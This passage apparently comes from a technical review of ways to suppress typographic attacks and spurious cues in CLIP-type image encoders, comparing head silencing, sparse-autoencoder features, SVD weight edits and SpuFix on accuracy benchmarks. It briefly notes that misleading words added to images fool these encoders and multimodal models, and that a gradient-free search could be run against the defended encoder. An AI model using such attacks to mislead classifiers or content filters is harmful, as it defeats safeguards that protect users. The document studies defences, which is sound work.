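In ViT-B, the highest-scoring head also responded to text that was already in the photographs. It attended strongly to the patches of some unedited ImageNet images, and many of these contained watermarks or copyright tags. Silencing this head might therefore weaken cues such as the carton watermark, though Hufe and colleagues tested only words that name a wrong label.

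The method was also applied to WhyLesionCLIP, a CLIP-type model for skin lesions. On one set of melanoma images, adding a misleading word to each image lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and silencing the heads brought it back to 81.4%. Silencing the heads also slightly raised accuracy on the original images, to 84.4%.

Hufe and colleagues consider it infeasible to test attacks tailored to their defence, because nobody can compute gradients through the choice of a word. But SLANT's search needs no gradients, so an attacker could run it on the edited encoder, just as they could on a system that crops or masks images.

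### Finding the same heads without labels

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, object that attention is an unreliable guide, because a head can give a text patch a high weight without passing on what the text says. They instead examine what each head's output represents, using a transcoder like the one Chen and colleagues trained to find concept circuits. In this transcoder, each feature belongs to a single head.

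Their main measure, the Clarity Score, needs no labels. For each feature, they take the images that activate it most strongly and compute the average similarity between their CLIP embeddings:

clarity = average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs of these images

A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its images look alike, while a feature for the brand name "Tamron" scores low because the name appears on unrelated pictures. A head's score is the average of its features' scores. In the last fifth of the layers, the method silences every head that scores more than one standard deviation below its layer's average.

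Low clarity could have other causes, since a feature for the colour red would also respond to pictures with little else in common. Liu and colleagues therefore suppressed heads one at a time and compared the size of each effect with the head's clarity ranking. The rank correlation was 0.71 for ViT-B/16 but only 0.40 for the larger ViT-H/14.

The measure also fails if the images used for scoring repeat the same few words. CLIP gives similar embeddings to pictures that contain the same word, so a feature that responds to the word appears to have a clear visual subject. With five words printed across the scoring images, the correlations dropped to 0.17 and zero. Computing the similarities with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, restored them to 0.59 and 0.28.

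A second measure calculates how much the text patches contribute to each feature, using images with text added at a known position. Its threshold comes from a small set of labelled images with misleading words, so only the clarity version needs no labels. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five encoders. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are the collections that include objects with notes. For the last column, an image-editing model added neon signs, billboards, watermarks and other text to ImageNet photographs.

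| Method | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Dyslexify, rerun by Liu and colleagues | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Dyslexify, as first published | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | not tested |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text contribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
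| Clarity Score, heads silenced only when unusually active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |

The clarity version does much better than Dyslexify on Disentangling, which has fewer than 200 images. On the other two collections with notes, it roughly matches Dyslexify's published results, which used more data than the rerun. It also beat the best of 20 random selections of heads on every encoder, although the margin was only 0.2 points on ViT-bigG/14.

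Liu and colleagues describe the loss on ordinary images as up to 1%, but that is the average over the five encoders. ViT-bigG/14 lost 3.3 points. The version in the last row reduces this loss to 0.4 points by silencing a head only when its output for an image is much larger than its usual output for images without text. But they again used labelled images with misleading words to set this threshold.

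Liu and colleagues acknowledge that silencing these heads makes the encoder worse at reading legitimate text, but they did not measure by how much. The best available indication is the word-recognition test by Hufe and colleagues, where a similar intervention lowered scores by 12 to 31 points. Liu and colleagues did not test severely warped text, text with very low contrast, or attacks that act through heads with middling scores. They also list handwriting as untested, although the notes in the photographs presumably include some.

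The benefit for multimodal language models is small. Dyslexify changes only the class token, but a model such as LLaVA also receives the patch vectors, which can still carry the word in the image. Liu and colleagues removed the selected heads' output from all vectors in the encoders of three newer models and asked multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text. On the hardest questions, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 66.1% for Qwen3-VL 8B and from 46.1% to 47.5% for Gemma-3 12B, and did not improve for InternVL3.5 8B. For Gemma, removing the output of randomly chosen heads worked just as well on the two easier question sets.

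### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Written words have their own heads, but a lake or a person's gender may not. A sparse autoencoder looks for finer units. It is a small network that expands an embedding e into a much longer list z and then rebuilds the embedding from it:

z = act(W₁e + b₁), ê = W₂z + b₂

Training makes ê as close as possible to e while keeping most of the numbers in z at zero. Each number in z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W₂ is the direction that feature adds to the embedding. An autoencoder that expands a 768-number ViT-L/14 embedding eightfold has 6,144 features. In a hypothetical example, a photo of a duck activates "webbed feet", "lake" and a few other features, and a user could then remove the direction for "lake".

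Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, built such a method, called DIAL. The user names the cue, such as "water background", and supplies a set of unlabelled images. DIAL has CLIP sort the images by whether they show the cue and gives every feature a score:

score = (average activation with the cue − average activation without it) × cos(feature direction, text embedding of the cue)

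The method selects features in order of absolute score, largest first, until they account for a chosen share of the total. It then projects their directions out of the embedding, partly or almost completely depending on the dataset.

DIAL corrects only suspicious images, those whose embedding is closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of the predicted class, or whose nearest neighbours mostly received a different prediction. In one comparison on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 69.2% when DIAL corrected only these images and 51.6% when it corrected every image.

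A second version, DIAL+, doesn't need the name of the cue. It switches off each feature in turn, then removes those whose absence most often changes the predicted label in suspicious images.

| Dataset and encoder | Worst group before (%) | Worst group, DIAL (%) | Worst group, DIAL+ (%) | Average before (%) | Average, DIAL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.9 | 83.5 | 83.4 | 84.3 | 85.5 |
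| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.4 | 52.8 | 42.3 | 68.5 | 71.9 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.9 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 83.7 | 82.6 |
| Skin lesions, BiomedCLIP | 42.2 | 68.4 | 65.5 | 70.2 | 70.7 |
| COVID-19 X-rays, BiomedCLIP | 44.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The 31.9% starting point on Waterbirds matches the tests by Lu and colleagues, where the best correction without labels reached 64.2%. DIAL is therefore somewhat better with ViT-L/14, but with ViT-B/32 it does worse than several methods in that comparison. The gain on the X-rays could be a single image, because 44.8% and 48.3% are 13 and 14 correct answers out of 29.

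DIAL relies on an autoencoder trained on the images of CC3M, although Yalavarthi and colleagues say that the method needs no additional data. The choice of autoencoder has a large effect. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, two other types gave worst-group accuracies of 41.5% and 56.0%, and an autoencoder trained only on the few thousand Waterbirds images gave 49.3%.

The benchmark may also make the features easier to separate than in practice. Because the Waterbirds test set is balanced, the "webbed feet" feature should be about equally active on both backgrounds and score near zero. In an ordinary image collection, most webbed feet are near water, so the same formula could select this feature as part of the spurious cue. Removing it would delete evidence for "waterbird".

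A more basic problem with DIAL+ is that a feature whose removal changes the label may be either a spurious cue or the decisive evidence. DIAL+ can tell the two apart only by how often each appears in suspicious images.

### Editing the weights

Gentile and colleagues need neither images nor an autoencoder. Their method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), examines the matrix W that each head applies before adding its result to the class token. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simpler parts:

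W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how strongly the head's input points along one direction, uᵢ, and adds a proportional amount of another, vᵢ, scaled by the singular value σᵢ. Every head in ViT-L/14 has 64 such parts, so the last four layers, which SITH analyses, have 4,096 in total.

To name a part, SITH builds vᵢ from the text embeddings of a few concepts. It adds one concept at a time, preferring those that match what remains of vᵢ and resemble the concepts already chosen. For one part, it chose "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california". GPT-5-mini then selects the parts that concern backgrounds, and SITH sets their singular values to zero.

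Removing the selected parts raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 47.9% to 70.6% and average accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7%. Removing the same number of random parts lowered both. Silencing whole heads chosen with Gandelsman's descriptions gave a worst-group accuracy 2.6 points lower, so working with smaller units helped only slightly.

The preference for related concepts makes the descriptions easier to read, but it may also hide that a direction combines different concepts. If a direction combined lakes with webbed feet, the procedure might pick "lake", then "pond" and "shore", and never pick "webbed feet". Even with 50 concepts, the descriptions did not fully reproduce every direction.

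SITH counts as inference-time mitigation even though it changes the weights, because it involves no training. Setting σᵢ to zero has the same effect as subtracting the corresponding part from the head's output each time an image passes through. The edit applies to every image, whereas a correction made during the computation can depend on the image, as in the selective version by Liu and colleagues. Reversing the edit requires only a copy of the original weights.

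### Neural PCA and SpuFix

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), by Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, predates all of these methods and both searched for cues and removed them inside trained ImageNet classifiers. These classifiers score a class by multiplying each number in their last internal layer by a weight for that class and adding the results. The paper's method, neural PCA, collects these products for all training images of the class and uses principal component analysis to find the patterns, or components, in which they vary most. The class score is then the sum of the components' contributions plus a constant.

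For each component, a person looks at the images that activate it most and decides whether they share the object or something else. This method revealed cues such as the bird feeder for "hummingbird" and the graffiti for "freight car", which Chen and colleagues later found again with concept circuits. The original researchers used such findings to assemble Spurious ImageNet, a collection of images that contain a cue but not the object. Hosseini and colleagues later tested prompts on this collection.

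The repair, SpuFix, subtracts a flagged component's contribution from the class score whenever it is positive. An invented example for "hummingbird", with a competing label that scores 7, shows what this does:

| Image | Feeder component | Bird component | Rest | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty feeder | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Hummingbird at a feeder, close up | 6 | 7 | 2 | 15 | 9 |
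| Hummingbird at a feeder, far away | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 5 |

SpuFix corrects the prediction for the first image and leaves the second unchanged, but the model now misses the distant bird, which it had recognised only with the help of the feeder.

The method suits ImageNet because its classes are fixed, and each has its own weights and many labelled training images. A person can inspect the components of a class once and reuse the decisions. In a zero-shot model, text embeddings replace the class weights, so the same arithmetic would work. But users can introduce a new label at any time, and each new label would need its own images and another round of inspection.

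### Components with two uses

All these methods assume that the part they remove carries mostly the spurious cue. For backgrounds, removing parts smaller than an attention head can make this more likely, because a head that responds to many kinds of scenery may also carry information about the object. Even then, whether the encoder can do without the part depends on the labels. For example, features for water may be a spurious cue when the labels are bird species, but they are relevant when one of the labels is "lake".

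Targeting smaller parts of the encoder is unlikely to solve the problem for written words. The heads that respond to a misleading note also respond to the brand name on a bottle, and the word alone doesn't determine whether it is misleading or useful. Liu and colleagues found that scrambled letters gave almost the same ranking of heads as real words in ViT-B/16, with a correlation of 0.98, so these heads seem to detect writing in general. Silencing them only for images with text protects ordinary photographs, but it still suppresses the brand name on the bottle.

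A developer who needs both abilities could keep two versions of the encoder and use the original for tasks that involve reading. This would not work for a content filter, which must read the words in a meme to recognise that it is hateful but also resist words added to mislead the filter.
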